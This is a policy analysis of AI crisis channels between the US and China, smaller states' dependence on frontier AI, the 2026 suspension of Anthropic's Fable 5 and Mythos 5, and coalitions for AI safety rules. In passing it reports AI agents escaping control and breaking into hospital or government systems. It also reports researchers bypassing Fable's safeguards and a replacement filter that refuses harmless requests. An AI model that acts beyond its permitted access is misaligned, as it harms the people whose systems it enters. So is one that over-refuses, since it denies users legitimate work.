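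A duty officer in each country must be able to take the call at any hour, read a technical report, find the hospital or the developer, and act without waiting for a minister. Triolo suggests using technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Those staff could handle an ordinary case, but Sisson says that one affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

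### Would Beijing believe the message?

A government that attacked a hospital on purpose might still call and say it was an accident. The value of the message therefore depends on how much more likely an honest government is to send it than a dishonest one.

Suppose Beijing at first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. It expects a message in 90 per cent of real accidents and a false one in 50 per cent of attacks. A message alone then raises the probability of an accident from 50 to only 64 per cent. If the message includes server records that an honest government would provide in 90 per cent of accidents, but an attacker would give up in only 10 per cent of attacks, the probability rises to 90 per cent.

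With the same numbers, the probability of an accident falls to 17 per cent if no message comes. When both sides trust a channel, silence looks like guilt, even if Washington is silent only because a company has not noticed what its own agent did or is still checking the facts. Setting up a channel without strong domestic reporting could therefore make some crises worse than they would be with no channel.

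Good evidence is also sensitive, because detailed logs could reveal what an unreleased model can do, and a description of how the agent got in could teach the recipient to enter similar systems elsewhere. Triolo thinks whether the channel will last through tense periods depends on how well the two sides protect such information. A short standard form could help. It might list when the agent escaped, which addresses it used, which systems it touched and whether the developer has stopped it, but leave out the model's design and instructions. Shutting the agent down at an announced time would be further evidence that the sender controls it, though not that it escaped by accident.

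An AI agent found in a power network would be harder to accept as an accident, especially if the agent were Chinese. American agencies said in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had hidden inside US infrastructure to prepare to disrupt it in a future conflict. China denies this. If an American grid operator found a Chinese AI agent in its network, Washington would initially think an accident much less likely than a similar operation.

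### Hotlines and rules for warships

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up that hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, Washington had taken nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Moscow. The hotline was a teleprinter link, so leaders had a written text to translate and think about.

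The hotline's best-known use, during the Six-Day War of June 1967, resembles the hospital case. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and an American carrier launched aircraft to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the planes were in the air. Soviet forces nearby could see that the planes' actions matched his explanation.

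The two superpowers later added agreements that required more than an open line.

| Arrangement | What it requires | Who communicates |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Keeping the line open; no duty to use it | National leaders |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Immediate notice of an accidental or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon | Governments, by hotline when urgent |
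| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Rules of conduct for warships and aircraft, special signals and yearly reviews | Ships' crews, naval attachés and senior naval officers |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, 1987 | Notices in agreed formats, such as warnings of missile tests | Permanent staff |
| US-China AI channel, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |

The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents is the closest model for a duty to report AI accidents, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres agreed in 1987 are the closest model for how to staff it. Staff at the centres exchanged routine notices every week, so the equipment worked and people at each end knew the procedure before any emergency.

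The Incidents at Sea Agreement has a different strength in that it tried to prevent accidents. American and Soviet warships had been deliberately maneuvering dangerously close to each other, and had sometimes collided. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships or obstruct their formations, and senior officers met each year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued even when relations were bad. An AI equivalent might require developers to isolate hacking tests from the internet, or make agents identify their owner to any system they contact.

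Rules of conduct for AI, however, would need monitoring inside companies, which the navies never needed. When two ships nearly collided, both captains knew it, but neither side noticed when OpenAI's agent was in the Australian Medicare portal. Navies also command their own ships, whereas governments would have to apply these rules to private companies.

The United States and China agreed on a presidential hotline in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008, but such links do not ensure that anyone will answer in a crisis. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to get anyone in Beijing to answer their calls. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, and Beijing said that Washington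 had not created the right atmosphere.

This is partly because Chinese officers often cannot speak for their government until senior leaders have settled on a position, which takes time. Chinese strategists have also argued that crisis links encourage risky American behaviour near China's coast, much as a seat belt might lead a driver to speed. That argument is weaker for AI accidents, because in the hospital case China is the victim and the message would help its own doctors. The need to wait for senior leaders still applies fully, so the channel needs technical staff with standing permission to answer.

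### Confidence-building, or as far as it goes?

Supporters of the 2026 agreements see them as a way to build habits that outlast the two leaders' friendship. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic first goal is for the two countries to exchange views on the risks. Such an exchange would be useful in itself, because disagreement about the risks is one of the obstacles to restraint.

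The timing also strengthens the supporters' case. In 2022 China cancelled military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In Shenzhen Xi asked for more coordination on AI despite the new American chip rules.

Sceptics think further agreement between the two countries will be harder to reach. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the limited September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argued that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Bessent has supported the dialogue, but in the interview about human control he also said America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

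Much of the present calm also depends on the personal relationship between Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Their relationship is a poor substitute for a staffed office, because the men are 80 and 73 and Trump has two years left in the White House.

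McGuire himself thinks dialogue can build confidence, so the two views are compatible for now. They differ over whether small steps lead to larger ones. In a stag hunt, honest accident reports would give a state some reason to trust its rival, because they show that the rival's government knows what its companies are doing and will admit mistakes. They would not show whether the rival had slowed down, which matters more in a race. The Soviet precedent is mildly encouraging, since the hotline came nine years before the first treaties limiting nuclear arms. But by then the two superpowers could count each other's missile silos by satellite.

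A minor accident would test the channel better than a major one. If an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, Washington will have to say something whether or not a channel exists. If the agent only copies a few files and nobody in China notices, telling Beijing would be embarrassing and bring no immediate benefit. A government that reported the accident anyway would give its rival evidence that it can be trusted, which is what confidence-building is supposed to do.

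## Do smaller states depend more on cooperation?

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 will connect only those two governments. If an American company's agent broke into a hospital in Nairobi, Kenya would have no such line to call and no authority over the company. Many politicians and scholars conclude that smaller states, meaning every country except the two leaders, need cooperation on AI more than the leaders do. Their argument has four steps:

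1. Smaller states face the dangers of frontier AI although they develop very little of it.
2. They cannot build most frontier systems, or inspect the ones that others build.
3. No smaller state can impose terms on the developers by itself.
4. Smaller states therefore gain more than the United States and China from shared rules, shared testing and secure access.

In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that great powers can act alone for now because they have the markets, armies and leverage to dictate terms, and that middle powers such as Canada or South Korea lack these advantages (Carney 2026, *Davos 2026*). He said a middle power that negotiates alone with a dominant state has to accept what it is offered, and competes with similar countries to be the most accommodating. His speech was mostly about trade and defence, but he said Canada was working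 with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies.

Singapore's diplomats have argued for decades that a small country is safest when rules bind everyone, since it will rarely win a contest of strength. In 1992 Singapore founded the Forum of Small States at the United Nations for countries with fewer than ten million people, and the group now has more than 100 members. In 2024 Singapore and Rwanda published an *AI Playbook for Small States*, which collects Forum members' experience of using and governing AI with limited resources.

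Scholars of international relations disagree more about how weakness affects what states do. In 1969 Robert Keohane distinguished middle powers, whose leaders think they can influence the world through a small group or an institution, from small powers, whose leaders doubt they can do even that. Baldur Thorhallsson, an Icelandic political scientist, later argued that small states need "shelter" from an international organisation or a larger state. On that view, a weak country has good reason to look for help, but it might do better to rely on a larger state than on a treaty.

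### Who gains most from a shared rule?

An invented example shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose that frontier AI gives every country a 10 per cent chance of serious harm each year, 6 percentage points from American developers and 4 from Chinese ones, and that good safety rules halve the risk from any developer they cover.

| State | Its risk if it acts alone | Its risk if both leaders adopt the rules | What the agreement adds |
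|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% | 5% | 2 points |
| China | 8% | 5% | 3 points |
| Any smaller state | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

The smaller state gains most because it has no developers to regulate. It depends heavily on the two leaders cooperating, but its own cooperation doesn't change the result, and it gets all 5 points whether or not it joins the agreement.

Real countries can do more for themselves than this, such as repairing weak websites, training hospital staff and watching for outbreaks. They also differ in how exposed they are. A country with few public services online gives a stray agent less to break into, but an engineered epidemic would do it more damage if its health system is weak. The breaches of 2026 hit American organisations as well as Australian ones, so they are evidence that smaller states share the danger, but not that smaller states face more of it.

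Smaller states are largely unable to build frontier AI, since they host only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest known clusters. They also cannot inspect it, with the one important exception of Britain, and even its access is insecure. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the British AI Security Institute test it first. It was the first time the company had left the institute out, although American organisations had access.

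Anthropic did not explain why it had excluded the institute. *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Minval Politika article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that some British officials suspected the Trump administration had asked for the exclusion, but nobody has confirmed this. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so American companies had not jointly refused access, and by October the institute again had early access to major models. Britain still relies on voluntary agreements to inspect them, and a company can stop honouring these at any time.

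The European Union is the main exception to the claim that smaller states cannot impose terms. Its AI Act binds foreign developers that sell there, because they want access to a large and rich market. But the EU has this power only over companies that are free to sell there, and in June 2026 the US government took that freedom away from one of them.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

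Three days later the company received an export control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

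| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | The government approves its return to a group of American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | The government lifts the controls; Anthropic is still working with it to readmit foreign partners |
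| 1 July | Available worldwide again | Anthropic announces that access is restored |

LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that American controls had until then covered chips and the tools behind AI, but not foreign access to the models. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials, and a "frenzied process" followed inside the administration, according to Tech Policy Press.

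Anthropic disputed the danger. It tested several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The change also affects foreign programmers, whose governments had no part in negotiating it.

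They had no right to a hearing either. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other American agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, which gave Britain useful knowledge of the model but no say over its withdrawal.

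The length of the suspension is weak evidence that smaller states depend more on others, because Americans lost access too. The order in which access returned is better evidence. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained Mythos first, while foreign partners waited. Foreigners may have been lucky that Anthropic could not tell its users apart, because the shutdown also gave American customers a reason to press for a quick end to it. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. A company with reliable nationality checks could cut off only foreigners next time, and Washington would hear fewer complaints from its own voters.

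Key (2026), in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, judged that the block caused minimal disruption because Fable had been out for only a few days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Key was more worried that such blocks could become frequent, which would leave British companies that build on American models always a step behind their American rivals.

### How governments reacted

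The European Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. France's minister for European affairs, Benjamin Haddad, argued that Europe could not remain an open market for technology that others design and control, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. By August, the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models.

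There is little sign that foreign protests shortened the suspension. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited two weeks of work with Anthropic and "alignment across the US Government" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

The order could also be defended on safety grounds. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, included "international partners and allies" among those whose security it served. If the flaw had been as serious as officials feared, withdrawing the model at once would have protected a hospital in Lyon as well as one in Ohio, and consulting twenty governments first would have taken time. But the allies could not judge whether the fear was justified. An agreement to send the evidence to their safety institutes when an order takes effect would address this without delaying the order. The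 best argument for such an agreement may be that it would be a small concession for Washington, since the allies have no way to force a larger one.

### A patron, several suppliers or a free ride

A smaller state might still do better by choosing a side. Britain already relies on the United States for technical support for its nuclear weapons, and governments that join Washington's technology partnerships can hope for easier access to chips. This is the shelter from a larger state that Thorhallsson describes, and it usually works well for close allies. But it failed them in June, when the order covered British and French citizens as fully as Chinese ones and allies got no earlier warning than anyone else.

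Playing suppliers against each other offers more protection against losing access. When Hugging Face found American tools too restricted to use against OpenAI's agents, it could turn to a Chinese model that no government could switch off. A writer for the think tank CEPA argues that officials in Washington habitually overestimate how unique American technology is, and Anthropic's finding about Kimi K2.7 supports this claim for the abilities that led to the June order. The most advanced models are harder to replace because the best open-weight models are some months behind.

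This strategy also has drawbacks. A country that wants the newest American chips may have to limit its dealings with Chinese customers. The American chip licences introduced in November cover three members of China's AI organisation (Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil), though this does not prove that Washington was punishing them for joining. Having a choice of suppliers also does not reduce the danger from accidents, because a government that switches from an American model to a Chinese one can still be exposed to stray agents from both countries.

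Free-riding means enjoying the benefits of an agreement without contributing to it. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1966 that the larger members of an alliance tend to contribute more than their share, because a small member gets most of the protection even if it contributes little. The invented example follows the same logic, which is reasonable for a US-China accord on testing because Kenya could not make such an accord much stronger by joining it.

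Free-riding on other countries' agreements works less well when the benefit depends on local knowledge. Two distant powers could agree on excellent tests in English and Mandarin but miss a safeguard that fails in Kiswahili. They could also agree to warn each other about accidents but leave Kenya out. A smaller state has to take part if it wants the rules to cover its problems.

### AI sovereignty and managed interdependence

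Several European researchers concluded instead from the events of June that Europe should build its own models. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said American models could be "shut off at any time", and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment on the scale of Airbus, the aircraft maker that European countries created together. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, however, thought Europe could not match models like Fable 5. He wanted governments to secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

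*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, treats AI sovereignty as a matter of degree. It concludes that almost no country can control the whole AI "stack", the layers that run from minerals and energy through chips, networks and data to models and applications. Too many of these layers have bottlenecks abroad. Trying to own everything can also waste public money on systems that nobody uses, protect weak local companies or give a government new tools for censorship.

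Their alternative is "managed interdependence", in which a government lists what it depends on at each layer, decides where it can realistically act, finds additional suppliers and partners, and writes its contracts and standards so that users can switch systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the same aim "agency under constraint" and judges it by whether a state can still switch providers and impose conditions.

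Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC all give money to Brookings, and most of them would lose sales if governments built everything at home. Brookings says donations do not influence its findings. The technical conclusion is hard to dispute in any case, since even the United States depends on European machines and East Asian factories. Suppliers and customers may reasonably disagree on the political question of how much independence is worth paying for.

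Britain is a good test case for the method because it is strong in some layers and weak in others. The last column applies the general advice to Britain.

| Layer | What Britain has | Where it depends on others | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Public investment in AI chips, and some chip designers | American designs and East Asian factories for the most advanced chips | Buying from more than one designer |
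| Cloud | Data centres on British soil | Amazon and Microsoft, which have to obey American law | Contracts that let a hospital or ministry move its data and software elsewhere |
| Models | Google DeepMind's laboratories in London | American owners, and American export rules | A tested open-weight model in reserve, and written access agreements |
| Skills | Strong researchers and a respected testing institute | Developers' consent to tests; American employers who hire British staff | Offering expert testing in return for early access |
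| Rules | Power to regulate what companies sell in Britain | No frontier AI law yet, and no power over an American export order | Legal powers for the institute, and standards shared with other countries |

Owning a data centre does not guarantee control of the cloud services that run in it. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, has warned that American authorities can demand data that American companies store in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

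The backup model is probably the quickest of these measures. Suppose a British hospital uses Fable 5 to summarise patients' records and suddenly loses access to it. If its staff have already tested an open-weight model on computers the hospital controls, they can switch to that somewhat worse tool. Otherwise, they must summarise the records by hand or trust an untested system with patients. The hospital would have to pay to maintain both models, and check the backup for hidden flaws. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen adds that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open models.

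British ministers also want something to bargain with. Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that the aim was to offer technologies "that no one else can do without". Judith Dada argues in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot* that this strategy is weak for a country acting alone, because technical progress can make a single speciality redundant. She also proposes that European governments host American data centres in return for firm agreements on access. This is meant to make reliance on American companies safer, and it would put more hardware under European jurisdiction, but it would also deepen that reliance.

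Many European businesses worry less about relying on foreign technology than their governments do. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that most European firms put performance and productivity ahead of full sovereignty. The EU relies on outsiders for more than 80 per cent of its key digital products, services and infrastructure. It is sensible for each firm to choose the best tool available each year, but together these choices make it easier to cut Europe off from technology it relies on.

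Every measure in the table protects access to AI, which is only part of the problem. If Britain had its own chips, cloud and models, the June suspension would have hardly affected it, but it would still have been vulnerable to a break-in by someone else's AI agent or a pathogen made with a model trained in another country. Money and planning can make a smaller state less dependent on foreign suppliers, but its safety will still depend on how foreign developers behave.

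### The two leaders also need help

In the invented example, an agreement is valuable to both Washington and Beijing because neither can contain the other's accidents. If the main danger were a system that nobody could stop, the United States would need Chinese restraint as much as Kenya does. The United States and China also have far more computer systems to lose, and both rely on foreign suppliers.

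Smaller states can do less without a deal than larger ones can. The United States can make itself somewhat safer by ordering its own developers to be careful, while a smaller state has to persuade someone else. In most negotiations the side that loses less from failure gets better terms, so smaller states need an agreement more but have less bargaining power. Carney proposes that they negotiate together, but that requires them to want the same thing.

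### Why many developing countries put access first

Kenya and Britain want different things from AI diplomacy. Britain has a testing institute to protect and companies that already build on the latest models, while Kenya has reason to ask for computing power, training and tools that work in its own languages. The Netherlands sells chipmaking machines that other countries need, and the United Arab Emirates has its own AI developers. Tanner and colleagues rank the European Union with the United States and China among the broad leaders because its members are strong in every layer of the AI stack except computing hardware.

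Governments ranked capacity-building above safety in the consultations before the UN's AI dialogue in July. That ranking combines rich and poor governments, so it cannot show what developing countries alone would choose, but their speeches and votes at the UN suggest that they would also put capacity-building first.

Part of the reason is that a health ministry with too few doctors can already see what it loses each year without good diagnostic software, while a catastrophe from frontier AI is uncertain and would probably begin in a laboratory abroad. A minister with a small budget will find it easier to justify spending on the first problem. Help with capacity is also easier to check than a promise of safety. A government can see whether a data centre has opened or a training course has taken place, but it can't see whether a company in California has become more careful.

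Some officials also fear that rich countries will use safety rules to keep others out of the market, and both Washington and Beijing encourage that fear when they court them. Samm Sacks of Yale Law School said developing countries do not want to be "a pawn" in their rivalry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American AI in a Changing World*. A government that distrusts both sides will want its own skills and equipment before it accepts limits written by others.

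Putting access first is risky if a country can't check the systems it receives. Installing foreign AI agents in hospitals and tax offices provides useful services, but it also lets a faulty agent do more damage. A country can rank capacity above safety and still support safety measures. Kenya signed the September declaration that called for mandatory testing, and it belongs to the international network of testing institutes. A team in Nairobi that learns to test models for the network can also test the ones that Kenya's hospitals want to buy.

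## Can a coalition of smaller states shape frontier AI?

Smaller states signed two joint texts on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, the Call for Control and the Paris call. In both, the signatories ask for outside testing and notice of serious incidents. Canada and Britain also proposed a permanent board and a G20 agreement. The United States and China signed neither text, so the coalition has to influence American and Chinese developers without their governments' help, or give those governments a reason to join.

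### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland launched the first text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September, just before world leaders met at the United Nations. The Finnish president's website lists 22 leaders and ministers behind it, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that Britain, France, Japan and India did not join.

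The signatories ask different things of three groups:

- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified outside evaluators
- governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

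The third request goes furthest, since no existing body is responsible for convening governments when AI reaches a dangerous level of ability. The text doesn't specify where the thresholds lie, which incidents are serious, or who would make the testing mandatory. The signatories could legally require testing for models sold in their own countries, but they did not promise to do so.

The Call remains open to other leaders. A month after its launch, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still listed twenty countries and the EU as supporters. It described the statement as just a call to action, but also as a possible sign that middle powers were building the networks they need to coordinate.

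### The Paris call

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants, some by video, on 9 November. Six governments signed the resulting text: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the Call for Control. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists four civil society organisations and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

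Anthropic and OpenAI are the most important names on that list, because several of the others do not build the most capable general-purpose models. Google and Meta did not sign. The US treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting without signing, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

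In Seoul, companies and governments had signed separate texts. In Paris they signed the same one, which assigns work to each.

| Who | What they undertake | What they still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, researchers and developers | A common framework for testing models and managing risks; a public collection of results that are not sensitive | Who runs the collection, and what is too sensitive for it |
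| Developers | To disclose abilities, limits and known risks, admit qualified independent testers, and be able to shut a system down | How much access testers get, and who orders a shutdown |
| Governments | To clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders, and open confidential channels for whistleblowers | Whose courts would hear a cross-border claim |
| All signatories | To strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and study a new mechanism for cooperation | Which incidents to report, to whom and how quickly |

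The promise on liability could matter a lot to a government in Australia's position. The promise on standards is weaker than it sounds. Signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", but the main national authority for OpenAI and Anthropic is American, and the Trump administration has said it needs no new AI-specific rules.

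According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's communiqué includes no timetable or penalties. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The Paris call is open to new signatories, but ABC Color still counted only six states in early December.

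### A board modelled on financial regulation

Canada wants something more permanent. Prime Minister Mark Carney and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, have proposed a "global technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018.

G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis, to look for weaknesses in the global financial system and coordinate responses to them. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the committees that write detailed banking standards. The United States and China both belong. Regional groups bring in officials from dozens of other countries.

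The FSB's decisions have no legal force. Members agree on a standard by consensus, and each then applies it through its own laws and regulators. Officials from other member countries later examine whether it has done so and publish their findings. Some of these peer reviews cover one country, and others compare all members on one subject. A government that lags behind risks embarrassment and the suspicion of investors and of foreign regulators who supervise its banks abroad. The FSB also publishes an annual list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital.

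This system can move faster than a treaty. In June 2026 the FSB proposed non-binding guidelines on using AI agents in finance, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The draft suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped that idea after consulting the industry, and by 15 October it had published a final version, which warned that agents do not reason like humans, as PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reported. But the guidelines cover banks that use AI and place no duties on the companies that develop it.

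An AI board could copy the Financial Stability Board's membership of working officials, regional groups and peer reviews without waiting for parliaments to ratify anything. It could also list the developers whose models pose the greatest cross-border danger, so that governments could apply stricter rules to them.

The national regulators are the hardest part to copy. Bank supervisors had legal powers and could inspect banks' books before the FSB existed. Few countries have an equivalent for frontier AI. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, according to Seers (2026) in *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB*. Reviewers could check whether Canada had implemented an agreed incident-reporting standard, but they could not review the United States and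 China, which have authority over most frontier developers, unless those countries joined.

The board had no members, charter or opening date by early December. Global News (2026) reported that Solomon said on 3 December that the need had become more urgent, but did not answer directly when reporters asked whether the board was confirmed. Days earlier, Canada had disclosed an apparently AI-assisted attack on its government's systems. In Shenzhen in November, Carney had told reporters that cooperation should "at a minimum" develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, according to NDTV. He had also put his views to Xi Jinping.

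Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) offers a reason to work on such a body even if the leaders will not join yet. It argues that the politics and economics of AI make coordination nearly impossible at present, so states and companies should prepare to use the aftermath of a crisis. Governments created the FSB in response to a crisis, and they could do so quickly because they already had a smaller forum of financial officials to expand.

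### Britain's year in the G20 chair

The G20 consists of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. Britain takes over its presidency from the United States in December 2026. The UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*, published in November 2025 under Keir Starmer, announced a programme about economic growth. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, told the UN on 22 September 2026 that he would make AI central to the presidency instead. He promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", as quoted in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). His model was the small working groups that the G20 used after the 2008 financial crisis to write principles, which each country then carried out.

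On 30 November Burnham set out four principles for what he now called a compact. Mediafax's *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa* (2026) lists them as human control, including the ability to intervene when a system goes wrong; openness about risks; independent verification of how developers manage them; and good use of AI's benefits. He has asked Britain's AI Security Institute to draft international standards with industry and to offer its expertise to other countries, according to El Balad.

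The compact had no text or signatories in early December. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* that Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree on it in November 2027 but has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act. Few people know what form it will take, according to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek site Enikos. A senior figure familiar with the discussions told Politico that Britain needed something like a "coalition of the willing". Britain was likely to begin with private talks and avoid any major move at the Miami summit in December.

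The G20 includes the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, and works by consensus, so either could block a compact on AI safety or weaken it until it resembled the New Delhi declaration. A coalition of the willing could agree on stricter terms, but probably without the governments that matter most. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain can lead on preventing loss of control but needs the United States and China to take part.

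This may help explain why Britain signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris call. Burnham presented Britain at the UN as an "honest broker" and, on the same visit, announced an AI partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). Not signing texts that the US government dislikes may make him more acceptable to it as a mediator. Britain's absence also leaves the coalition without the smaller state that knows most about testing frontier models.

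### What could smaller states withhold?

Smaller states control several things that frontier developers need. Each could in principle be a source of leverage, but using it would cost something.

| Asset | Main holders | How they could use it | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-printing machines | The Netherlands | Refuse export licences to buyers that reject safety terms | Lost sales for ASML, and American retaliation |
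| Fast memory for AI chips | South Korea | Put safety conditions on sales | Damage to a leading export industry and to a military alliance |
| Chip manufacturing | Taiwan | Put safety conditions on deliveries | Risk to the American support it needs against China |
| Large markets | The EU, Japan, India | Keep out models that fail independent tests | Later access for their own businesses; possible tariffs |
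| Talent | Britain, Canada and many others | Hire researchers for public testing and safety work | Salaries that can compete with American companies |
| Data-centre sites and power | Norway, Canada, the United Arab Emirates | Make safety rules a condition of building permits | Investment that goes to a less demanding country |
| Testing expertise | Britain and other countries with institutes | Offer trusted tests in return for early access | Little, but developers can refuse |

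Dutch chipmaking machines look like the coalition's strongest asset. ORF America's *Beyond ASML* explains that ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on advanced chips. The Netherlands could therefore stop deliveries on its own, but it would need partners to share the retaliation. ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington a way to retaliate. Existing chips would also keep working, so a refusal would restrict future computing power without stopping any model now in training.

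*Challenges to Chokepoints* points out that nobody has tested empirically how much leverage middle powers can get from controlling such parts of the supply chain. Its main case is the negotiation between the United States and the Netherlands from 2022 to 2024 over exports of ASML machines. The United States wanted to keep the machines from China and got the Dutch government to restrict exports, so the smaller power used its monopoly on the larger power's behalf.

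The best Dutch chipmaking machines are harder to use as leverage for safety because China already cannot buy them. Withholding them now would mainly hurt American developers and the factories that make their chips. An embargo would therefore shrink the American lead over China and leave less room for precautions, unless China accepted limits too.

The coalition also includes few of the chip suppliers. The Netherlands signed both texts, but South Korea, Japan and Taiwan signed neither. South Korea and Japan belong instead to Pax Silica, the American-led supply group, which the EU joined in June after France initially objected. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that middle powers without a framework of their own still side with Washington by default.

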